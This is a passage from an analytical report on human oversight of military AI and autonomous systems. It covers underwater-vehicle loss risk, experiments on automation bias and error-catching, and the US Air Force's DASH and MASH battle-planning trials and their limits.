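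Those figures follow from the curve only if the 48 monitored kilometres are part of the 100. The chance of failing between kilometre 48 and kilometre 100 is 4.7 per cent. If the vehicle travels a further 100 kilometres under ice after the monitored stretch, as the mission description suggests, the risk is 8.1 per cent for each mission and about 15 per cent for both. The director might well have accepted the higher risk too, given the discovery, but a formal method is useful to a decision-maker only if everyone agrees which kilometres are included.

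The director approved the missions, and Autosub3 completed both after a short test. Its survival is weak evidence about whether 9 or 15 per cent was the better estimate, because the vehicle would probably have come back in either case.

Critics had objected that the method relied on the history of a single vehicle and on speculative judgements about its faults. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) replied that a thorough study of one vehicle's whole life is still worthwhile. They acknowledged that Griffiths himself had been the expert in earlier assessments, a weakness that the eight outside experts later reduced. After the collision there was no time to consult outsiders, so the centre's staff again made the judgement themselves. Brito and Griffiths (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for predicting risk of autonomous underwater vehicle loss*, call formal expert judgement time-consuming and look for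 a way to reuse judgements in new environments. A navy that has to decide overnight would need a similar method.

### From glaciers to minefields

Much of the procedure would suit a military vehicle. A commander can set an acceptable risk of loss for each mission, so a person still makes that decision even when software calculates the odds. Monitoring would also suit military use. A UUV bound for a distant coast could spend its first 50 kilometres near its mother ship, which could recover it if it broke down.

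The fault history transfers only if the vehicle stays much the same. Ghost Fleet Journal points out that each Ghost Shark payload changes what crews must inspect and understand. Dropping 12 mines also changes a vehicle's weight and balance mid-mission. A navy with three payloads may therefore need three partly separate fault records, each almost empty when the vehicle is new.

The larger gap is enemy action, because an enemy, unlike ice, can search for vehicles and change its methods after seeing one. If faults give a 5 per cent chance of loss and enemy action separately gives 30 per cent, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.70, or 33.5 per cent. Halving the risk from faults would lower that only to about 32 per cent. The risk from the enemy matters most, but there is no fault log for it, so intelligence officers would have to estimate it with much less evidence than the Autosub experts had.

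A military vehicle can also return having failed its task. The minehunting vehicle with the unnoticed gap in its survey would count as a survivor on the Autosub curve. A navy would therefore also need to estimate the chance that a mine remains in a channel the vehicle has reported clear. It could measure part of this risk by laying dummy mines in known positions, on seabeds like the one where the vehicle will work, and counting how many it finds. The consequences of a loss also differ. When Autosub2 was lost under the ice, its instruments were lost too, but an enemy who recovers a military UUV may learn about its sensors, its software and the limits its commander set.

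## Controlled experiments on people who use machine advice

When a minehunting vehicle returns, its software may already have marked the objects it classifies as mines, and a sailor then decides which marks to accept. A Patriot crew asked to approve a launch also has to judge a machine's advice, but with far less time. Researchers can rarely tell from real operations how well people make these decisions, because they can't repeat an operation under the same conditions without the software. In an experiment, they know the right answer, choose when the machine will be wrong, and count how often people notice.

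The National Academies committee doubts that a human-AI team will outperform either member alone unless people can predict what the machine will do, trust it to the right degree, use its output to make accurate decisions and control it in time. Experiments give some idea of how often those conditions hold.

### People, machines and the two combined

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expresses each of its 370 comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

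People with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74 per cent of people without it. But the combination did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.23.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
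| People chose from fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created text, images or other content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |

One of the pooled studies illustrates the last two rows. It used the same screen layout for several tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

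Many military decisions, such as identifying a contact as friend or foe, or choosing to fire or hold, are choices from fixed options. On this kind of task, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone. That result isn't enough to justify removing the person. Where law or policy requires a human decision, the useful comparison is with people working unaided, and people did better with machine advice than without it.

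In October 2026 the same team published a follow-up that covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the papers and extract the results, yielding 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Again, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* of 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.35), although only 171 comparisons could test the second point. Almost none of the studies had been in the first analysis, so this is a real replication. Its main weakness is the extraction, because the team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

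The new analysis also found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a job. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 data, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, and only three experiments divided the work in advance. The finding is exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, but it is a reason to question the usual military arrangement, in which a person approves or rejects a complete machine answer.

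### Nine countries and one military academy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a simple version of an air-defence crew's task to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

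Reliance on the AI first rose and then fell with knowledge of the technology. People with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. This rose to a peak of 25 per cent among people in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent among those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little overestimate what they know. A short introductory course might therefore make soldiers rely on AI more, though the study did not follow people as they learned.

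Changing an answer also doesn't necessarily mean relying too much on the machine. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is almost guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively.

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently from the public. Kahn and colleagues later gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age and education. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, and the public 52 per cent. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the answer, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those shares include rounds where the AI was right. When the AI was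 wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, according to the study's statistical model.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and treats this as algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high. It appears to be a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, because the totals match the expected number of those rounds. The advice was right in about half of them, so participants would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, many had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

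Cadets paid more attention than the public to evidence about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Military education may explain the difference, but so may the fact that the cadets were volunteers from a selective academy who took the survey three years after the public did.

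### Sonar, live fire and groups of drones

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, by Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), is closer to real work. Its 36 participants were active-duty personnel trained to search sonar data for threats on the seabed. They stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four searches of up to three hours each. In three of the searches, software circled suspected targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle and rated their confidence from one to five. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Its error rates matched those of equipment in service, and the researchers kept them secret.

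Operators' accuracy with the software held up through the night, but their confidence ratings became a poorer guide to whether they were right. This matters because commanders use those ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object. The operators also came to trust the software less, although it had not changed. The study cannot show that the software kept accuracy up, because nobody searched without it while tired. Each search also contained five targets of the main type, whereas real operators often search a whole area and find none.

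*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a live-fire experiment with 12 American military police soldiers. They wore goggles that dimmed their vision and carried rifles with an identification aid that was 100 or 60 per cent reliable. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had a significant effect, but 12 people are too few to give precise error rates.

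Cummings and colleagues reviewed older simulations with several drones in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007). Ruff and colleagues found that people with up to four drones did better when they had to approve each plan than when the software would act unless they vetoed it. But having to approve a plan did not ensure that operators checked it. In a simulation of armed drones by Dunlap and colleagues, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and at higher levels of automation they attacked more objects that were not targets. Approving everything also takes time, and in other experiments Cummings found that the performance of operators who had to do so could drop sharply as the workload grew.

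*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) measures how well people check a machine's recommendations. In a simulation, 131 students each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions, with 25 seconds per mission to weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. With a full explanation on screen, students accepted 91 per cent of the correct recommendations and rejected 73 per cent of the wrong ones.

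### The arithmetic of a human check

If a machine errs at rate *e* and a person catches a share *c* of its errors, the error rate falls to *e*(1 − *c*). For example, if the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the person catches 80 per cent of its errors, the remaining error rate is 2 per cent.

That formula leaves out the good advice that people reject. If *r* is the share of correct recommendations they turn down, the full error rate is

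*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

In the vehicle simulation, *e* was 25 per cent, *c* was 73 per cent and *r* was 9 per cent, so the students chose wrongly in about 13.5 per cent of missions when they had the software's advice. The software alone would have been wrong in 25 per cent, and the students alone were wrong in about 17 per cent of their practice missions, so the combination seems to have done better than either. This fits the 2024 meta-analysis, because the students alone were more accurate than the software alone.

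If the software improved until it was wrong only 1 per cent of the time, and the students behaved as before, they would miss software errors in 0.27 per cent of cases and introduce errors in another 8.9 per cent by rejecting good advice. Together, the students and software would be wrong about nine times as often as the software alone. To make fewer errors than the software alone, the students would have to reject fewer than one in 136 correct recommendations.

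The two kinds of mistake seldom do equal harm. An officer who wrongly rejects a recommendation to fire may lose a few seconds or let a missile through, while one who wrongly accepts it may kill a friendly pilot. A commander could reasonably accept many more mistakes of one kind to avoid a few of the other. But the commander needs to know both *c* and *r* to make that choice, and a test that reports only overall accuracy doesn't provide them.

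### Why people catch fewer errors

The share of machine errors that people catch varies widely. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly. The table shows how many of 100 machine errors would remain if people caught the shares seen in these experiments.

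| Who checked | Share of cases they got right despite wrong advice | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Students choosing vehicles | 73% | 27 |
| The same task, with the software "highly confident" | 64% | 36 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 54–55 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | 80 |

All these people could find the right answer in what they were looking at. People may be unable to do so when they and the machine depend on the same faulty display, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. Suppose a machine gives wrong answers 5 per cent of the time and a person normally catches 80 per cent of them, so that 1 per cent of the final answers are wrong. If half the machine's errors come from a sensor fault that also corrupts the person's screen, the person catches none of that half. The overall share caught drops to 40 per cent, and 3 per cent of the final answers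 are wrong. Adding a second officer who is just as good but reads the same screen lowers this only to 2.6 per cent. If the two officers had independent information, it would fall to 0.2 per cent.

A machine that is working normally may still make most of its errors in conditions where people also struggle. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* reproduced this pattern in a submarine periscope simulator. Its 98 students saw 96 ship images, a third each in clear weather, haze and fog. The aid was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. It therefore made two-thirds of its errors in fog and the rest in haze. A hypothetical person who catches 90 per cent of errors in clear weather, 60 per cent in haze and 30 per cent in fog would catch 60 per cent in a test with errors spread evenly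 over the three conditions, but only 40 per cent with this aid.

**Rare errors** are harder to catch because people check a highly reliable machine less, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that both experts and novices become complacent. A modest improvement in the software can therefore make the combined result worse. If the software's error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent but the share of errors people catch falls from 70 to 30 per cent, the rate of uncaught errors rises from 3 to 3.5 per cent. A large improvement avoids this effect, because if the software errs 1 per cent of the time, the rate of uncaught errors cannot exceed 1 per cent even if nobody checks.

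When time is short, people may not check every item. In the vehicle simulation, correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average. If recommendations arrived every five seconds, an operator working at that speed could examine 45 per cent of them and would have to accept the rest unread, so the share of errors caught would fall from 73 to 33 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

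### Explanations, confidence scores and warnings

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they mostly help people accept correct advice, not reject wrong advice. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from them. The 2026 one found that people gained more from AI that explained its output, though this was again an exploratory result. Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment may help to reconcile the two. In some missions the display showed only how the software weighed each factor, while in others it also showed the software's calculations and predicted outcomes. The fuller version raised acceptance of correct advice from 86 to 91 per cent and made decisions about a second faster. Rejection of wrong advice rose only from 72 to 73 per cent, although participants could have found the mistakes by checking the figures on the display.

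So the explanation lowered *r* but did not change *c*. That is useful for assigning vehicles, but much less so for a crew whose worst mistake is to accept a false alarm. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Tatasciore and colleagues tested 193 people on a similar task. They report that fuller explanations helped participants reject bad advice from the less reliable software but did not stop them from over-accepting advice from the more reliable software. They suggest that people who expect good advice do not read the explanation closely. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that extra information improved decisions only when the software also made a recommendation.

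Confidence scores had no overall effect in the vehicle simulation. Half the students saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had been told in training meant 90 or 60 per cent. They used the labels, rejecting 74 per cent of wrong advice with the lower label but only 64 per cent with the higher one. Their extra suspicion of low-confidence advice and extra trust in high-confidence advice cancelled out. Pilots in an earlier study of icing decisions, which Tatasciore and colleagues review, followed bad advice less often when they could see the system's current confidence, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

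The labels in the simulation were accurate, but real ones may not be. A classifier that reported high confidence about an unfamiliar aircraft would make people less cautious just when they needed caution.

Simply warning people that an AI can err does little to stop them from following its mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images by whether dark or light cells were more common, and the AI was wrong about one type of image. People without AI misjudged 4 per cent of those images, compared with 35 per cent of people's judgements with AI and no warning, and 32 per cent with AI and a warning. The warning made more difference in a later phase, when the error rate was 24 per cent without it and 15 per cent with it.

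Practice with the machine's actual errors should teach people more than a warning does, but there is little evidence that it does. The students in the vehicle simulation each saw about 50 wrong recommendations, with feedback every time, and still accepted more than a quarter of them. Training can also make people too distrustful. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which an aid's mistakes on easy targets made people distrust it on hard ones, where it was perfect. A course on machine errors therefore has to teach where the machine is reliable as well as where it fails, or it will raise both *c* and *r*.

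*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two simulations in which people gave an answer before seeing the AI's feedback, which was random. Their accuracy still fell by about 20 per cent, so answering first did not ensure an independent check. They were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian ally than a judgement that someone was an enemy, which is safer than the opposite tendency.

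Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output for themselves. This makes sense because a second source, such as a call to the carrier or a fuel gauge reading, can catch errors that people can't find by studying one screen, however closely. But a crew under missile attack may not have time to check a second source.

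### From students to trained crews

Percentages from students and online volunteers don't apply directly to military crews. West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as similar members of the public. The 2026 meta-analysis also found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants. An experienced air-defence crew would probably recognise more errors than the students in these simulations did, if it had enough time and a display that showed the errors.

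The general tendency to follow wrong advice carries over better to trained crews. When the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as beginners but still got more than half of the cases wrong. Experts, like beginners, also check less when a machine is usually right. It is less certain that explanations would affect a trained crew as they affected the students, because a specialist might spot a bad calculation that a beginner would miss.

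Laboratory results could also overstate how well people catch machine errors. The software in these experiments was wrong in a quarter, a third or half of cases, and the students choosing vehicles learned after each mission whether they had been right. A crew may go months without a serious machine error, and may never find out about the ones it missed. It could therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the students' 73 per cent, even though it is more skilled.

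One option is to test crews on their own equipment. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the US Air Force's DASH 2 trial, in which trained battle managers worked with AI tools. To measure the catch rate, *c*, testers have to plant errors. Planting many makes the crew more alert than it would be on an ordinary night, but if only one in every 100 recommendations contains a planted error, the crew has to work through 2,000 to meet 20 errors. If a crew caught 15 of those 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true catch rate would still run from about 51 to 91 per cent.

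## The US Air Force's battle-planning experiments, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025 the US Air Force has brought trained crews and software companies together in Las Vegas for two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The companies watch the crews plan operations, then write AI tools to help them and revise the tools as the crews try them out. The best-known result is from September 2025, when the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the top tool's plans workable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote.

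The experiments follow a model that Colonel Jonathan Zall developed for the Air Force in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. Each of the first three DASH rounds focused on one of those 13. Suppose a crew spots an unknown ship near a friendly base. The crew first works out what it could do about the ship, such as watch, warn or attack it. If the crew chooses to attack, it picks a weapon and an aircraft to carry it. It then builds the full course of action, with a route, a tanker, a jamming aircraft and timings.

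### How a round works

Crews first fight a simulated battle with the tools they use at their home bases, which gives the Air Force a baseline. The companies then write their software and try it in similar simulations, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. The work is unclassified, which makes it easier for companies to join, but crews have to use approximate weapons data instead of real figures.

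Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, who helps run the series, distinguishes it from a test, which people enter "expecting to pass". The Air Force's own staff analyse the results, which it uses to write requirements for software it may buy later. Researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory measure the crews' performance and workload. This is a sensible way to find out what to build, but it doesn't provide an independent evaluation.

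| Round | Task | Software teams | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what could be done about an object | Four companies, one military team | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions; errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon | Six companies, one military team | Recommendations in under 10 seconds; 30 times more options; accuracy on a par with people's |
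| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full course of action | Six companies, one military team | Software: under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool. People: about 19 minutes, 48% viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Six companies, one military team | One officer's estimate of five or six tasks in the time one used to take |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and build courses of action | Companies and military teams | No performance figures |

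In DASH 1, crews worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools, according to the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Some of the increase in speed may have come from practice on the first scenario.

DASH 2's figures are harder to interpret. The Department of War reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is far more than anyone could read. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the tools ranked their suggestions by the commander's intent and the changing situation. A crew would therefore look only at the top of the list. This makes the quality of the ranking more important than the number of options,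 but officials have published no score for the ranking.

Officials also gave different figures for speed. Major General Robert Claude, a senior member of the team behind DASH, said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, whereas people took 16 minutes to produce three, which makes the software 120 times faster at producing a set of plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that it was 400 times faster per plan. The official figure is 16 times faster. This may include the time a person needs to choose a plan, which would make it the most useful of the three figures, but the Air Force has not explained it.

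A tool whose accuracy is "on a par" with people's will still produce many more bad plans if it generates many more plans. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force thinks a single correction would have raised the share above 90 per cent. If a tool generates 6,000 plans and 70 per cent are valid, 1,800 are bad.

### Why plausible plans failed

Claude said that some of DASH 2's plans were not "completely viable". In his example, the software chose an infrared-guided weapon, which finds its target by heat, without considering that the sky was cloudy. The weapon was real but the wrong choice, whereas the "hallucinations" in the title of The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* normally means that software invented something. Looking up the weapon in an inventory would reveal an invented missile, but not a real one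 that can't detect its target through cloud.

Missing information caused some of these failures. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit hosting DASH, told DefenseScoop that some experiments produced wrong decisions because the Air Force had not given the software any weather data. A person would have considered the weather without being told to.

Suppose an infrared missile hits 90 per cent of the time in clear weather and 20 per cent in cloud, while a radar-guided missile hits 70 per cent of the time in either. If the chance of cloud is *p*, the infrared missile's overall chance of a hit is

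0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p* = 0.9 − 0.7*p*

The radar-guided missile is the better choice once the chance of cloud exceeds 29 per cent. Software without weather data in effect treats that chance as zero, so it always ranks the infrared missile first. Generating ten plans instead of one doesn't help, because all ten leave out the weather.

Badly organised data caused other errors. A captain who took part in DASH 2 said tools gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise particular messages, and companies struggled to combine data from different sources. Claude also blamed the schedule, because two weeks left no time to build in "all the checks and balances".

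Tools based on language models can also fail by guessing figures instead of calculating them. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, published by the US Army War College, describes a planning tool called Donovan that did this with movement times. A plan based on such guesses can read well and still have the tanker arrive after the fighters run out of fuel. Connecting the language model to a route calculator would largely solve this, provided the model gives the calculator the right distances and speeds.

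Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors take more expertise to correct than blatant ones. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the purchase of Air Force command systems, wants to keep AI's tasks narrow enough that operators have a good sense of what the answer should look like. That conflicts with one of the main attractions of the DASH tools, their ability to suggest ships, satellites and cyber operations that an air crew would not have considered. A staff sergeant in DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he was not trained to make full use of other services' equipment. He would also have found it hard to check a plan that relied on that equipment.

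Checking takes time as well. If an officer needs two minutes to examine each plan, ten plans take 20 minutes, which is longer than people needed to write three of their own. An officer who reads down the list and stops at the first plan that looks sound will usually finish much sooner, but may stop at a bad one. Suppose 30 per cent of the plans are bad, and the officer catches 75 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the good ones. The share of accepted plans that are bad is then

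(0.3 × 0.25) ÷ (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 11 per cent

If the faults are so subtle that the officer catches only 25 per cent of them, the share rises to 26 per cent. AFCEA quotes Finney as promising that a human will always make the final decision, but that safeguard is much weaker when the officer catches so few of the faults.

### Ninety-seven per cent against 48

DASH 3 gave American, Canadian and British operators harder problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. The software took account of risk, fuel, timing and routes. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the official results and reports that organisers saw no hallucinations. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 per cent figure is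 therefore little evidence that the tools could now avoid the kind of mistake that had spoiled plans in DASH 2.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, said the human operators had about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to read beforehand and one hour for the problems. Organisers deliberately put them under stress. Most had trained only for air operations, and one junior airman had no experience of electronic warfare. The software received the same 20 pages, but the company with the best score had standardised every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its tool could use.

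Some of the 49-point gap may therefore come from better-prepared data. People might also have done better with a clean, searchable table instead of a stack of documents. Some companies may have had more than two weeks to prepare, since many had stayed on from DASH 2. But crews in a war will also face unfamiliar problems under pressure, and the result is reasonable evidence that software can help them most in those conditions.

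The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, while the 48 per cent figure is for people in general. Officials gave no scores for the other tools. If all seven teams' tools produced viable plans 90 per cent of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one tool got 29 or 30 right, which is about 97 per cent or better. Luck could easily explain a difference between 90 and 97 per cent, but could hardly explain one between 48 and 97. A fairer comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

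Counting individual plans may also exaggerate the gap, because a commander needs only one good plan for each problem. The table combines the number of plans from DASH 2 (three from people and ten from software) with the viability rates from DASH 3.

| Chance of at least one viable plan | People, three plans | Best software, ten plans |
|---|---|---|
| Each plan succeeds or fails independently | 86% | Over 99.9% |
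| All plans for a problem succeed or fail together | 48% | 97% |

The truth is probably somewhere between the two rows. An airman who knows nothing about jammers may get all three plans wrong for the same reason. And the first row is useful to a commander only if someone can tell which plan is the good one.

Officials have not said how many problems DASH 3 included. A large number of plans would not make up for a small number of problems. If there were 20 problems with 15 plans each, and results for the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, the 300 plans would provide only as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.5), or about 38, independent plans.

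The scoring standard is also unclear, because the Air Force counted plans that were "viable and tactically valid" without publicly defining either term. A plan that uses the last long-range missiles on a minor radar station may be feasible, but few commanders would approve it. The Air Force has not said whether the judges knew which plans came from software. That knowledge could have biased them for or against the tools.

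None of the official accounts describes a live opponent who tried to defeat the plans. A plan that works against a fixed scenario can fail once the enemy moves, and an enemy who learns that the software favours a certain route can wait there. In November 2026 the Air Force's head of studies and analysis, Eliahu Niewood, said the service would use AI for both sides in future wargames. But *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that he also said the fog of war was not something "we really know how to incorporate", even for the American side.

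Finally, the viability rates of 97 and 48 per cent are for software alone and people alone, respectively. The Air Force intends people to use the software, but it published no viability rate for the two together. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. A commander would therefore receive a plan drafted by software and revised by a person, which could be better or worse than the draft. The viability of these revised plans is worth measuring because, in laboratory experiments, people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone.

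### Linked tools in 2026

Generating a course of action is only one of the 13 battle-management decisions. Ohlund said none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of the decisions in an experiment called MASH (the M stands for "Multi"). In each simulation, one company's tool identified what to act on, another company's tool matched weapons to it, and a third company's tool built the plan. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools.

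Errors can accumulate when the tools are linked. If three tools are each right 97 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and nobody corrects mistakes along the way, the whole chain is right about 91 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, it is right 73 per cent of the time. A chain of 13 tools would be right only 67 per cent of the time even if each tool reached 97 per cent. A crew that checks the output between steps would do better, but each check would use some of the time that the software saved.

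In the best-known figure from MASH, Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six. The official account, Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes him, but this is one officer's estimate, and his team had also gained a week of practice. The airmen and Space Force personnel in MASH used the tools, advised the developers and evaluated the output. Combining these roles helps developers improve the software quickly, but people who helped shape a tool are not ideal judges of it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

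The July 2026 round, which the Air Force reported in September, fixed some of the earlier weaknesses. Its scenarios changed the rules of engagement during the battle, and software compared crews' baseline runs with their runs using the companies' tools in real time. Ohlund said the round focused on game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, and gave crews problems with no perfect answer. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports these changes but gives no figures for speed, viability or errors. Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for DASH, said the data confirmed that air and space operators face the same mental challenges. That finding may help the Air Force decide what software to buy, but it does not show whether the crews' plans improved.

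### A trial that could answer the question

A better trial would compare people alone, software alone and people using the software on the same kinds of problem. Half the crews would use the software first and half would use it second, so that practice did not favour either condition. Another group would work without AI but with the same clean, searchable data as the software. If this group did nearly as well as the crews with AI, the Air Force could gain much of the benefit by organising its data better.

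The developers would hand over their finished software before seeing the test problems. In DASH, they adjust it between similar simulations, which may fit the tool to one scenario. The Air Force could choose the best tool on one set of problems and publish its score on another, so that luck in the first set would not inflate the published score. Some problems should contain traps, such as cloud over the target, an out-of-date fuel figure or a late message that forbids a route.

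Experienced officers from outside the programme would score the plans without knowing who wrote them. They would use a published standard with separate marks for whether the forces could carry out the plan, whether it stayed within the commander's limits and whether it served the purpose. An opposing team would then try to defeat each crew's chosen plan. The organisers would record how long each crew took to choose, including time spent reading and checking.

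The smaller the difference such a trial has to detect, the more problems it needs. About 15 independent problems in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 48 and 97 per cent. Distinguishing a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time from one that is right 97 per cent would take more than 200 in each group. At 19 minutes each, 200 problems would take unaided crews about 63 hours in total, or roughly eight hours for each of eight crews.

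The Air Force has already used some conditions that would suit the trial. In November 2025 the unit that hosts DASH ran a separate experiment, Capstone 2025, with tools closer to being ready for service, including Maven. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* (2025) reports that organisers added weather, closed air bases and limited the supply of weapons. But Capstone can't confirm the 97 per cent figure, because it tested different tools and DefenseScoop gives no viability rates for them.

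### Britain's Intelligent Ship

In its Intelligent Ship project, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, studied how several AI agents and several people could work together in a warship's command team. *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, by Tate and Cooke, reviews the project's three phases. Companies first built agents for separate jobs, such as navigation, engine control and damage assessment. In the second phase, Dstl connected the agents in a simulator, and its military advisers used them in a naval scenario. The third phase was the design of an air-defence team from scratch, with people's roles based on the work to be done instead of on existing Royal Navy posts.

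Unlike the tools in MASH, which worked one after another, Intelligent Ship's agents worked side by side and could produce conflicting plans. For example, as a missile approaches, one agent might recommend a turn to port to give the ship's laser a clear shot, while the navigation agent rules out the turn because of shallow water. A third agent might calculate that the ship lacks the power to run the laser at full strength while accelerating. The project tested another agent, trained by trial and error using rewards, to settle such conflicts. The team also considered fixed rules for some decisions, which are easier to explain but work only in situations that somebody foresaw.

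Conflicting recommendations can also show a crew that something is wrong, whereas in MASH a mistake by the first tool could pass unnoticed to the other two. But if an arbitrating agent turns the conflicting plans into one ranked list, the crew may never learn that there was a conflict. Tate and Cooke want operators to be able to examine the reasons for a recommendation. The list should at least mark where the plans conflicted.

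In the trials, operators also sometimes couldn't tell whether an agent had failed to find a plan or was still calculating, which affected their trust in it and their grasp of the situation. DASH's measures of speed and viability would not detect this problem, which a status light might be enough to fix. Tate and Cooke also argue that if a system changes its level of automation during a battle, operators must always know which decisions are theirs. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to ready in 2003 apparently did not know that the system was in automatic mode.

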